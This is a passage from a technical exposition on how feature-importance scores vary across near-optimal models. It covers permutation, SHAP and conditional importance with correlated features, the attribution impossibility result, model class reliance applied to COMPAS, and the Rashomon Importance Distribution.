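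The number of rule sets grows exponentially as the limit rises, so the researchers also developed ways to count and sample them without a full list. One method picks random groups of rules and requires a rule set to contain an odd number of rules from some groups and an even number from others. Each requirement removes about half of the rule sets. After ten requirements, about one in 1,024 remains, so the algorithm can list those and multiply their number by 1,024. It repeats this with new random groups and takes the median. For the credit data, it estimated 2,810 rule sets, within 0.2% of the true count. To sample, the algorithm draws at random from the rule sets that remain.

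In a Rashomon set of 2,003 rule sets for the COMPAS data, samples of 400 had almost the same feature frequencies as the full list. The precision of these estimates depends mainly on the sample size, so 400 models drawn uniformly from $10^{12}$ would give about the same precision. But a sample can easily miss rare features. A feature used by only one model in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing among 400.

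### Selection frequency and substitutes

The simplest summary of a list of $N$ models is the selection frequency of each feature,

$$\hat\pi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{j\in S_m\},$$

where $S_m$ is the subset that model $m$ uses. It shows how many models use a feature, but not how heavily they rely on it, which is what model class reliance measures.

If the list is complete, a frequency of 100% means that every model in the class that stays within the tolerance uses the feature. An analyst can check this without a list by searching for the best model that leaves the feature out. If that model's objective exceeds the limit, the frequency is 100%.

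Lower frequencies are harder to interpret. Suppose a diagnosis requires one of ten interchangeable measures of nuclear size, and every near-optimal model uses exactly one. If the models are split evenly among the measures, each measure appears in 10% of the models. A texture feature that helps a little and has no substitutes might appear in 40%. By frequency, it would rank above all ten size measures, even though the diagnosis requires one of them.

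Counting the group corrects this. For a group of features $G$, the group frequency is the share of models that use at least one member:

$$\hat\pi_G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{S_m\cap G\neq\varnothing\}.$$

Every model uses at least one of the ten measures of size, so the group's frequency is 100%. The individual frequencies also add up to 100%, but only because no model uses two of these measures.

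Sometimes a model needs more than one member of a group. In the household example, any two of income, spending and saving determine the third. If the near-optimal subsets are the three pairs, each feature appears in 67% of them and at least one of the three appears in all of them, but you can't tell from these frequencies that every model needs two. The analyst should therefore also record the smallest number of group members that any model uses.

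The list can be used to find groups of substitute features. If $A$ and $B$ are substitutes, replacing $A$ with $B$ in a listed subset should usually produce another listed subset. This works better than grouping by correlation, which would put the two interchangeable coin-flip features in separate groups.

Duplicate features can distort frequencies even when they are counted as a group. Suppose a model needs either feature $P$ or feature $Q$, and both work equally well, so each has a frequency of 50%. If a laboratory then records $Q$ in ten interchangeable ways, there are ten models with a version of $Q$ for each model with $P$. The frequency of $P$ falls to 9% and that of the $Q$ group rises to 91%, although the task has not changed. Treating the ten versions as one feature before counting the subsets restores the 50%. Counting trees instead of subsets causes the same problem, because a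 subset whose splits can be arranged in many ways is then counted many times.

Limiting the length of the list also changes the frequencies. Suppose each of ten signals has one best feature and two substitutes, and every substitution raises the loss by the same small amount. If all combinations are within the tolerance, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ subsets, and each best feature appears in a third of them. The best 1,000 subsets have at most three substitutions each, and each best feature appears in about 72% of those. Frequencies from a capped list, such as Liu and Lodi's 1,000 subsets, can therefore make features look harder to replace than they are.

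Short lists may still be enough to identify the most important features. Arslan and colleagues scored each feature by how much the listed trees got worse when the search could not use it. The top five features from the best 100 trees largely matched those from the best 10,000 in 26 of 29 datasets, but the complete rankings agreed well in only 17.

### Model class, penalty and tolerance

A list of near-optimal models covers only one class of models, and trees and linear models can need different features, as in the coin-flip example. A list of trees also depends on the thresholds available, because a feature can look useless if the analyst split it at the wrong values. When Heile and colleagues gradually added thresholds in their ArborEnum experiments, most of the features that appear in near-optimal trees turned up early, but on some datasets new ones kept appearing until late in the search.

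The penalty and the tolerance together determine how many extra errors or useless splits a listed tree may have. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has five leaves and an error rate of 10%, so its objective is 0.15. A tolerance of 10% then admits any tree with an objective of up to 0.165. A tree with four leaves may have an error rate of 12.5%, a quarter higher than the best tree's. The best tree with one useless split added also passes, with an objective of 0.16. Any feature that can split one of the five leaves therefore appears somewhere in the Rashomon set, even if it is pure noise.

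With a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 0.1575, so no tree in the list has a useless split. Removing such a split lowers the objective by λ, and no tree has an objective below 0.15, so every tree with a useless split has an objective of at least 0.16. In general, the list contains no useless splits if ε times the best objective is smaller than λ. Noise features can still appear in the listed trees if they happen to reduce training errors.

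Limiting the number of features without penalizing each one does not offer this protection. If nine of 1,000 features already meet the tolerance and the limit is ten, adding any of the other 991 gives another near-optimal subset. A list of 1,000 subsets could then consist almost entirely of the same nine features, each time with a different tenth.

Arslan and colleagues point out that users rarely know the right tolerance in advance, and that setting it far too high can produce billions of trees. One way to avoid choosing a tolerance is to report, for each feature, the smallest tolerance that admits a model without it, which takes one search per feature. In the regression example, the best pair without radius has an error of 11.0 instead of 10.8, so radius stops being necessary at a tolerance of about 2%. Texture remains necessary up to a tolerance of 34%, because the best pair without it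 has an error of 14.5.

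## What one model's importance scores show when features are dependent

Most analysts have importance scores from only one fitted model and don't know the other near-optimal models. If some features can replace others, many models would have predicted equally well, so the scores partly reflect which one the training procedure happened to produce.

### Three models with identical predictions

Suppose two instruments record the same quantity without error, so the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical. Both have variance 1, and the target is $Y=2X_1$ plus noise of variance 1. These three linear models make the same prediction for every case:

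$$2X_1,\qquad X_1+X_2,\qquad 3X_1-X_2 .$$

Their scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are:

| Coefficients | Permutation importance | Removal and refitting (LOCO) | SHAP values for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 8, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3, −1 | 18, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

The SHAP values are for a case where both features are one unit above average. The method draws unknown values independently of the known ones.

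Shuffling a feature replaces its value $x_j$ with the value $\tilde x_j$ from another case, which changes the prediction by $\beta_j(\tilde x_j-x_j)$. The feature here has variance 1, so the difference between two independent draws has variance 2, and the squared error rises by $2\beta_j^2$ on average. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the general rule in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the average rise is $2\beta_j^2$ times the variance of the feature.

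Permutation importance correctly describes how much a model's error would rise if an instrument broke and began to produce random readings. If the first instrument broke this way, the squared error would rise by 8 in the first model and by 18 in the third. An engineer who maintains the instruments needs these numbers, and needs new ones whenever someone replaces the model. The SHAP values correctly describe how each formula arrives at its prediction.

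The zeros for removal and refitting show that either feature can be removed without loss if the other is kept. Removing both raises the squared error by 4, and shuffling both together, so that they stay equal, raises it by 8 in all three models. Only the scores for the individual features differ between models.

More generally, every model with coefficients $b$ and $2-b$ makes the same predictions, and its permutation importance for $X_1$ is $2b^2$. This importance can be any number from zero upwards, which is why some researchers report the range of scores across models instead of one score.

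### How training divides the credit

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This sum is 4 for the first model, 2 for the second and 10 for the third. All three fit the data equally well, but an equal split has the smallest penalty. Ridge regression therefore gives both copies the same coefficient, slightly below 1 because the penalty also shrinks their total.

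Splitting a coefficient equally among copies can make an important signal look weak. If there are ten copies instead of two, each has a coefficient of about 0.2 and a permutation importance of 0.08. An unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.3 and the same variance has an importance of 0.18, so it ranks above all ten. Yet it accounts for 0.09 units of the target's variance, while the copied signal accounts for 4.

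The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 2 for the first two models and 4 for the third. This rules out the third model, but the penalty is the same for the first two and for any other split without a negative coefficient, so the result can depend on a detail of the software, such as the order of the columns. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to keep only a few from each group, as Chen and colleagues note. They found that the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, spreads importance across more features.

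Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each on the errors left by earlier trees. Suppose the first tree splits on feature A, which has a near-copy B. The split removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both become less useful to later trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* argues that A keeps a slight advantage because it still fits the remaining errors better, and that this advantage accumulates over many trees. In a simulation with five equally important features correlated at 0.9, the top feature's share of the group's importance grew steadily with the number of trees. When the same number of trees came from separately trained models, the top feature's share in the models' average stayed flat.

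A larger boosted model can therefore give a less reproducible ranking. In the same study, the ranking from a model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938 for consistency over repeated runs, compared with 0.958 for the usual practice of keeping the best of several tuned models. The difference is small, and the usual practice itself scored only 0.376 on the breast-cancer data, where many features overlap.

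A random forest trains its trees independently, on random samples of the cases, and usually considers only some of the features at each split. With 400 trees and two exact copies of a feature, each copy gets about 200 of the first splits, give or take about 10, so the two receive nearly equal importance. Adding trees makes their shares more equal. But the forest also uses a slightly noisy copy whenever the better original is not among the features being considered, so a feature that belongs to no Markov boundary can receive a large share of the importance.

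### Impossible inputs

The three linear models give the same prediction whenever $X_1=X_2$, which is always the case in real data. Their permutation scores differ because shuffling creates inputs in which the two features are unequal. Shuffling creates unrealistic inputs in other datasets too. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses sex produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

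A linear model applies the same formula to such inputs. Flexible models have few or no training cases nearby, so their predictions there depend on how the algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that is a weighted sum of ten features, five of them with a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks ranked the features in the same order. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

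They explain the error with a smaller example. The target depends only on $X_1$, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. The training cases lie along a diagonal, from low values of both features to high values of both. Shuffling $X_2$ can move a case from the low end to a corner where $X_1$ is low and $X_2$ is high, and there are almost no training cases there. Each tree must make a prediction for that corner. Some trees average cases from the low end of the diagonal, and others use cases from the high end. The forest's prediction therefore rises when only $X_2$ changes, and $X_2$ receives importance even though it doesn't affect the target.

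Linear regression has a milder form of this problem when training data are limited. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that the permutation importance of an irrelevant but correlated feature doesn't vanish as the number of test cases grows. Suppose the target is $2X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and an analyst fits a regression to 100 cases using $X_1$ and an irrelevant feature whose correlation with $X_1$ is 0.99. The irrelevant feature's importance on new data then averages about 1, but it would average zero if the two features were uncorrelated. More test cases make the importance estimate more precise but don't correct the fitted model. With 10,000 training cases, the average falls to about 0.01.

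### What conditional importance changes

Conditional permutation importance replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features. For exact copies, the only plausible value of $X_1$ is the one it already has, so the score is zero for both features in all three models. If the features are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho$ and the model is $2X_1$, the importance of $X_1$ is

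$$8(1-\rho^2).$$

The score falls from 8 at a correlation of zero to 1.52 at 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.99. Borgonovo and colleagues emphasize that it measures how much the model gains from the information in $X_1$ that $X_2$ lacks. Like LOCO, it can be close to zero for every feature in a group even when the task requires the group. But it depends on the fitted model, which LOCO does not, and it is zero for any feature the model ignores.

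The analyst has to estimate which values are plausible. One method predicts $X_1$ from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back. This can still produce impossible values. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.98 plus an error of 0.05 gives 1.03. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each feature's ranks to a normal scale, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back, which keeps every value within the observed range. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original if the converted features are jointly normal, which may not be true of real features.

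Every such remedy needs at least one more model. Conditional importance needs a model of the feature itself, and removing a feature requires refitting the model of the target without it.

Conditional SHAP also fills in unknown values that are plausible given the known ones, but for exact copies it gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ one unit each in all three models, even the first, which never uses $X_2$. Whichever feature becomes known first reveals the whole prediction and gets all the credit, and SHAP averages over the two orders. Conditional permutation gives both features zero because it measures what each one adds when the other is already known. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "conditional" alone whether a group of substitutes will share the credit or all get zero.

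Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend ignoring the dependence between features for almost all purposes, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, because the alternative evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Both objections are correct. Conditional SHAP credits the unused copy in the first model, and the version that ignores dependence gives $X_2$ a score of −1 in the third model, a negative contribution that can't be observed separately in any real case.

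### The attribution impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking of features can meet three requirements when near-optimal models disagree about the order. The requirements are:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
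- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair first, with no ties.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose two near-optimal models score features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$.
3. A stable ranking also puts $j$ first for the model that gives $k$ the higher score.
4. The ranking is therefore not faithful to that model.

For example, $2X_1$ and $2X_2$ are equally good models of the target, and no ranking of the two copies is right for both.

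The first two requirements conflict even without completeness, because under the definition above, a tie is unfaithful to any model that gives the two features different scores. Completeness matters only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning that the ranking never contradicts a model's order. A ranking with ties can be faithful to every model in this weaker sense, which Caraker and colleagues use when they recommend averaging scores over models and reporting ties.

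Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Any application still requires showing that the premise in step 1 holds. It holds for two features that play exactly the same role in the data if some model scores them differently and the model class allows their roles to be swapped. Swapping them then gives an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order.

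For features that are similar but not identical, the premise depends on the tolerance. Suppose the target is again $2X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, but $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1$. The best linear model that gives both features the same coefficient is $X_1+X_2$, and its expected squared error is 1.02 instead of 1. At any tolerance above 2%, some linear models that give $X_2$ the larger coefficient are therefore near-optimal. At a smaller tolerance, every near-optimal linear model gives $X_1$ the larger coefficient. If the correlation is 0.9, the tolerance has to exceed 20% before the order can reverse.

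Conditional SHAP reduces the disagreements but does not remove them. In a linear model with two jointly normal features of equal variance and correlation $\rho$, when both features are one unit above average, the gap between their conditional SHAP values is $1-\rho$ times the gap between their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.99, the gap is only 1% as large but has the same sign, so two models whose coefficients put the features in opposite orders still disagree.

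### How large the imbalance is

The proof says nothing about how unequal the scores of two similar features will be. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

between the importance of the feature that the first tree uses and that of another feature in its group. This result needs two further assumptions. The first is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The second is that, in a model with $T$ trees, the two features get

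$$\frac{T}{2-\rho^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

splits. The factor $1-\rho^2$ is the share of the second feature's variance that the first cannot predict. Dividing one count by the other gives the ratio. Lean can verify this deduction, but it can't verify that real boosted trees satisfy the assumptions.

Their own measurements show that the second assumption fails at high correlations. They trained boosted trees on simulated data and counted the splits:

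| Correlation | Ratio from the formula | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

A single split extracts only part of a feature's signal, so the paper also proposes a corrected ratio, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, and estimates $\alpha$ at 0.60 for trees with one split. The corrected ratio fits much better but cannot exceed 2.5, so the imbalance grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1 only in the idealized version.

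The analysis of the lasso assumes that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. This assumption is too strong. If the target is $X_1+X_2$ plus noise and the features have a correlation of 0.5, the lasso has a unique solution in the full population, and by symmetry that solution must give both features the same coefficient.

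### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features in each model by average absolute SHAP value and compared the order within pairs whose correlation was above 0.5 in absolute value. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models (more than 10%) ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

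The criterion is easy to meet in a dataset with many correlated pairs. If a pair's order reverses in only 5% of all possible training runs, it still has a 7.5% chance of reversing in three or more of 20 runs. With ten independent pairs like this, there is a 54% chance that at least one makes the dataset count as unstable. That pair may be unimportant, since two nearly useless features can easily change places. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models often fail to detect a pair that is truly unstable. That is true of a single pair, but searching over many pairs pushes the estimate upward. The survey is good evidence that most such datasets contain some unreliable comparisons, but weak evidence about how often the main conclusions change.

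In the breast-cancer data, prominent features do change order. Across 50 models, worst perimeter and worst area appeared in their less common order 48% of the time, and worst radius and worst perimeter 36% of the time. The average SHAP values of worst perimeter and worst area are close, at 0.940 and 0.901.

Such reversals require features that are both dependent and similar in importance. In records of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order stayed stable.

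The random seed matters only if the algorithm uses random numbers. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of cases and features, all 50 models gave the same ranking. But when they trained each model on a different 80% of the cases, 45 pairs became unstable, compared with 67 when they changed only the seed. Fixing the seed hides the instability, because another sample of patients would still change the order.

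### When the deployed model is all that matters

One can object that none of this makes a score wrong. If the one model a bank uses rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income, it doesn't matter that a retrained model might have rejected it because of debt. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a fixed ranking, and that problems arise when models are retrained or compared.

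The objection is right for questions about one model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, in order of SHAP score. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores ignored the dependence among features than when they were conditional scores, which account for it. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model has to change the features it uses.

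The same reasoning limits what Caraker and colleagues can conclude about audits. They say that auditing whether a model uses a proxy for a protected attribute, such as a postcode that indicates race, is a coin flip if the proxy has a close substitute. But an auditor can establish how much the predictions of a lender's existing model depend on the postcode, even if chance determined which model the lender ended up with. The result holds only until the lender retrains the model, so a model that is retrained every month has to be audited every month.

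Retraining can also change the main reason a lender gives for rejecting an applicant. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 lending models used five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. Each reason could be accurate for its own model. An applicant who acts on a reason by raising their salary may reapply after the model is updated and find that the advice no longer applies.

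Importance scores can describe a model correctly without supporting a scientific claim about the world. Suppose one laboratory's model ranks perimeter above area as an indicator of malignancy, and another laboratory's model ranks area above perimeter. Both laboratories can describe their models correctly, but neither has shown that one measurement is more informative about malignancy than the other. To show that, they would have to take a model that uses perimeter but not area and a model that uses area but not perimeter, and compare their predictions on new patients.

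Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than the version that ignores dependence, because the lasso had dropped some of the 40 in favour of correlated genes. Conditional SHAP is therefore useful for choosing which genes to test in an experiment, but it doesn't identify the causes, since a gene with no effect also gets credit if it is correlated with one of the 40.

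Retraining a model can reveal that a comparison between features depends on the training run, but agreement between runs may only reflect how the algorithm works rather than a fact about the world. For example, ridge regression always gives two exact copies of a feature equal coefficients, even if one records the cause and the other is a by-product.

### Neural networks that agree on the answer

Neural networks start from random weights and are usually trained on cases in random order. Many also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these three sources of randomness separately and together. For each setting, they trained 100 networks on each of five datasets, three with tables of measurements and two with images. They kept the networks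 whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best. The tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

The researchers then compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case, and measured how many of the most important features each pair shared. In the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer than networks that differed only in the order of the cases or in dropout. These differences were weaker for images, but the image networks also had a different design, so either the data or the design could be responsible.

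The number of near-optimal networks was a poor indicator of how much they differed, so counting them can't replace comparing them. In the tabular data, varying the starting weights often left the fewest networks within the tolerance, yet these networks differed the most in both their predictions and their important features.

The comparison covers only cases where both networks gave the same answer, so different answers cannot explain the different scores. The pattern held for four scoring methods, so a flaw in one method is less likely to have produced it. Even so, Apicella and colleagues caution that different scores don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

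Even a single fixed network can have several explanations. One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part that reproduces a certain behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to tell whether two binary inputs differ and tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in 535.8 ways on average. None of the networks in their larger set of experiments had exactly one such reading. These networks are far simpler than language models, but language models can also have several circuits for one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying an item from earlier in a sequence, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from the same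 model differed in structure, but tests showed no reliable sign that they performed different computations, so a different circuit need not mean a different mechanism.

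## Measuring importance across near-optimal models

If an importance score depends on which near-optimal model the training procedure happened to produce, one remedy is to compute the score for all of them. Fisher and colleagues do this with a range that they call model class reliance. It builds on their ratio version of permutation importance, $\mathrm{MR}_j(f)=e_{\text{switch},j}(f)/e_{\text{orig}}(f)$, where the numerator is the loss with feature $j$ scrambled. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest value of this ratio in the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_\varepsilon$:

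$$\mathrm{MCR}_j^-=\min_{f\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\mathrm{MR}_j(f),\qquad \mathrm{MCR}_j^+=\max_{f\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\mathrm{MR}_j(f).$$

The definition also works if reliance is the difference between the two losses. A model that ignores the feature then has a reliance of 0 instead of 1.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | No near-optimal model relies much on the feature |
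| low | high | Some near-optimal models rely on it heavily, and others hardly at all |
| high | high | Every near-optimal model relies on it heavily |
| high | low | Impossible, because the lower bound cannot exceed the upper |

*Variable Importance Clouds* gives examples from a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. A reliance of 1.00 means that a model doesn't use the feature. Reliance on sunny weather is 1.00 across the near-optimal logistic regressions. Reliance on whether the person never drinks coffee ranges from 1.19 to 1.31, so every good model uses that feature. Reliance on whether the coupon expires in one day ranges from 1.00 to 1.06, so some good models use it a little and others not at all.

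Fisher and colleagues conclude that an analyst can discard a feature with little loss of accuracy if the upper bound on its importance is low. This is safe for one feature at a time, but the losses can add up when an analyst discards many. Suppose a target is the sum of 100 independent features, each with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise of variance 1. Dropping one feature raises the squared error by 1%, and dropping all of them doubles it.

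### Two copies of one feature

In the earlier example with two identical features, all linear models with coefficients $b$ and $2-b$ are equally good. Their reliance on $X_1$, measured as a difference in squared error, is $2b^2$. If the model class allows only non-negative coefficients, $b$ lies between 0 and 2, so reliance on each feature ranges from 0 to 8. If the coefficients are unrestricted, reliance has no upper bound.

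The lower bound of zero for each copy means that a model can omit that copy if it uses the other. The task still requires the information they share. Scrambling the two copies together raises the squared error by $2\cdot 2^2=8$ in every one of these models, so the lower and upper bounds for the pair are both 8.

With a tolerance, the bounds also depend on how similar the features are. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the target is still $2X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and the tolerance is 10%. For linear models with unrestricted coefficients, the ranges are roughly:

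| $\rho$ | Reliance on $X_1$ | Reliance on $X_2$ | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 to 9.3 | 0 | 6.7 to 9.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 to 14.3 | 0 to 0.9 | 6.7 to 9.3 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 36 | 0 to 9.9 | 6.7 to 9.3 |
| 1 | 0 to no limit | 0 to no limit | 6.7 to 9.3 |

At a correlation of 0.9, every near-optimal model uses $X_1$, but at 0.99, $X_2$ can replace it within the tolerance. The model with the highest reliance on $X_1$ at 0.99 is $4.24X_1-2.24X_2$, whose two terms partly cancel until the analyst shuffles the values of one feature. The range of reliance on the pair does not change with the correlation.

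A group's importance range is only useful if the group contains all the substitutes. If the group includes two copies of a feature but leaves out a third, its lower bound falls to zero again. There are usually too many possible groups to test them all, so the analyst has to propose groups from subject knowledge or from the substitutions seen in a list of near-optimal subsets.

### How to compute the bounds

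A single random shuffle gives a noisy estimate, so Fisher and colleagues average over every way of giving one case the feature value of another. To find the lower bound, they turn the ratio into a series of easier problems. For a trial weight $\gamma$, they find the smallest value $h$ that any model in the class can reach for

$$\gamma\, e_{\text{orig}}(f)+e_{\text{switch}}(f).$$

Every model's total is then at least $h$. If $h$ is not negative, dividing by $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$ shows that any model whose ordinary loss is at most $\ell$ has

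$$\mathrm{MR}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{h}{\ell}-\gamma .$$

For example, if the loss limit is 1.1 and the smallest total at $\gamma=1$ is 3.3, no near-optimal model has a reliance below 2. A binary search then finds the value of $\gamma$ that gives the tightest bound. For positive $\gamma$, each step of the search amounts to training a model on an enlarged, weighted dataset that also includes the cases with swapped values.

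The upper bound is harder to compute because the search has to favor models whose loss rises when the feature is scrambled. With squared error, Fisher and colleagues can compute it for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to a set of reference cases. For many other model classes, including neural networks, they leave exact computation as an open problem. A heuristic search can still look for models with extreme reliance on the feature, but the true range may be wider than the one it finds.

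An analyst with a complete list of models can score a feature's importance in each one. Xin and colleagues did this for sparse decision trees, including trees that predict who will accept a coupon for a bar. Two features recording how often a person goes to bars had by far the highest lower and upper bounds on importance. A random sample of 25% of the trees was usually enough to recover the bounds. Liu and Lodi report ranges over the best 1,000 sparse linear models, measuring importance as the rise in loss when they delete a feature's term from the fitted formula. A capped list like this can make a range too narrow, because the models it leaves out may rely on the feature more or less than any on the list.

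### Race, sex and a recidivism score

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but other inputs could act as proxies for it. Its formula is proprietary, so the researchers trained models to predict the score it gave to each of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

They scrambled race and sex together as one group. Age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony formed a second group. They used 500 defendants to fit a reference kernel regression and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated squared error.

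| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Refitting without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some near-optimal models do not use race or sex, and scrambling both raises the loss of any near-optimal model by at most 56%. We could not have learned this from the reference model's 1.09, because another equally good model might have relied on race far more. The range for race and sex does not overlap the range for the other three features, which supports the conclusion that race and sex matter less to the score.

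Applying the result to COMPAS requires the extra assumption that some near-optimal model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody outside the company can check this. Strictly speaking, the ratio is undefined for COMPAS, because it divides by prediction error and COMPAS predicts its own score without error. The study is stronger evidence about what is needed to predict the score than about how the company calculates it.

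The upper bound of 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, accurate or not, because the penalty on complex models rules out anything higher. A weaker penalty could have raised the bound.

### Variable importance clouds

Separate ranges do not show which combinations of scores can occur in the same model. For the two copies with non-negative coefficients, each range is 0 to 8, which might suggest that a model could have a reliance of 8 on both or 0 on both. Neither is possible. The reliances $r_1$ and $r_2$ always satisfy

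$$\sqrt{r_1}+\sqrt{r_2}=\sqrt 8 ,$$

so the possible pairs lie on a curve from (8, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 8).

A variable importance cloud represents each near-optimal model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. One cannot draw the cloud directly for more than three features, so *Variable Importance Clouds* plots it for two features at a time. A downward slope along the edge of a plot suggests that the two features can substitute for each other.

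The paper tests this on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, this time predicting whether they reoffended within two years. Among near-optimal logistic regressions, reliance on prior offences reaches about 1.13 and reliance on race reaches about 1.05, but no single model reaches both. When reliance on race is near its maximum, reliance on prior offences lies between about 1.025 and 1.075. Models on the edge of the near-optimal set that rely less on prior offences have to rely more on race to keep the same accuracy. There is no such trade-off between prior offences and age.

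Comparing reliance across near-optimal models can help someone choose a model. In the coffee-shop data, the best logistic regression has a reliance of 1.10 on whether the driver has somewhere urgent to go. An analyst might distrust that feature because the survey did not put anyone in an urgent situation. The near-optimal model that relies on it least has a reliance of 1.06. Its loss is 3% higher than the best model's, and it relies slightly more on most of the other features, including whether the shop is on the driver's way.

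Plots of two features can still miss patterns that involve three or more. For example, ten measures of nuclear size might be interchangeable. A model that relies little on two of them may then be using one of the other eight, and the plot for those two will not show which.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

A Rashomon set can change a great deal with the sample used to compute it. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated dataset of 124 cases. The number of near-optimal decision trees varied from ten to more than 10,000. Reliance on one feature, measured as a difference, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that a model can be good without relying on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that all good models rely on it.

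Their method combines the samples instead of trusting one:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample $b$ from the data.
2. Find its Rashomon set, $\mathcal R_b$.
3. Compute the importance of feature $j$, $\phi_j$, for every model in that set.
4. For each value $k$, record the share of these models whose importance is at most $k$.
5. Average the shares over many samples.

With $B$ samples, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal R_b|}.$$

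Suppose one sample has four near-optimal models, with importances of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and another has two, with importances of 1 and 4. The shares of models with importance at or below 1 are 75% and 50%, which average to an estimate of 62.5%. Each sample counts equally, however many models it produces. Repeating this calculation at other importance values gives a distribution, from which the analyst can read the median importance or the share of models that use the feature.

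Donnelly and colleagues prove that 738 samples are enough to bring the estimate at any given $k$ within five percentage points of its value for unlimited resampling, with 95% confidence. More resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative original dataset. To connect the distribution with the true process behind the data, they also assume that if the near-optimal models have nearly the same distribution of losses as the true process, those models also have nearly the same distribution of importances.

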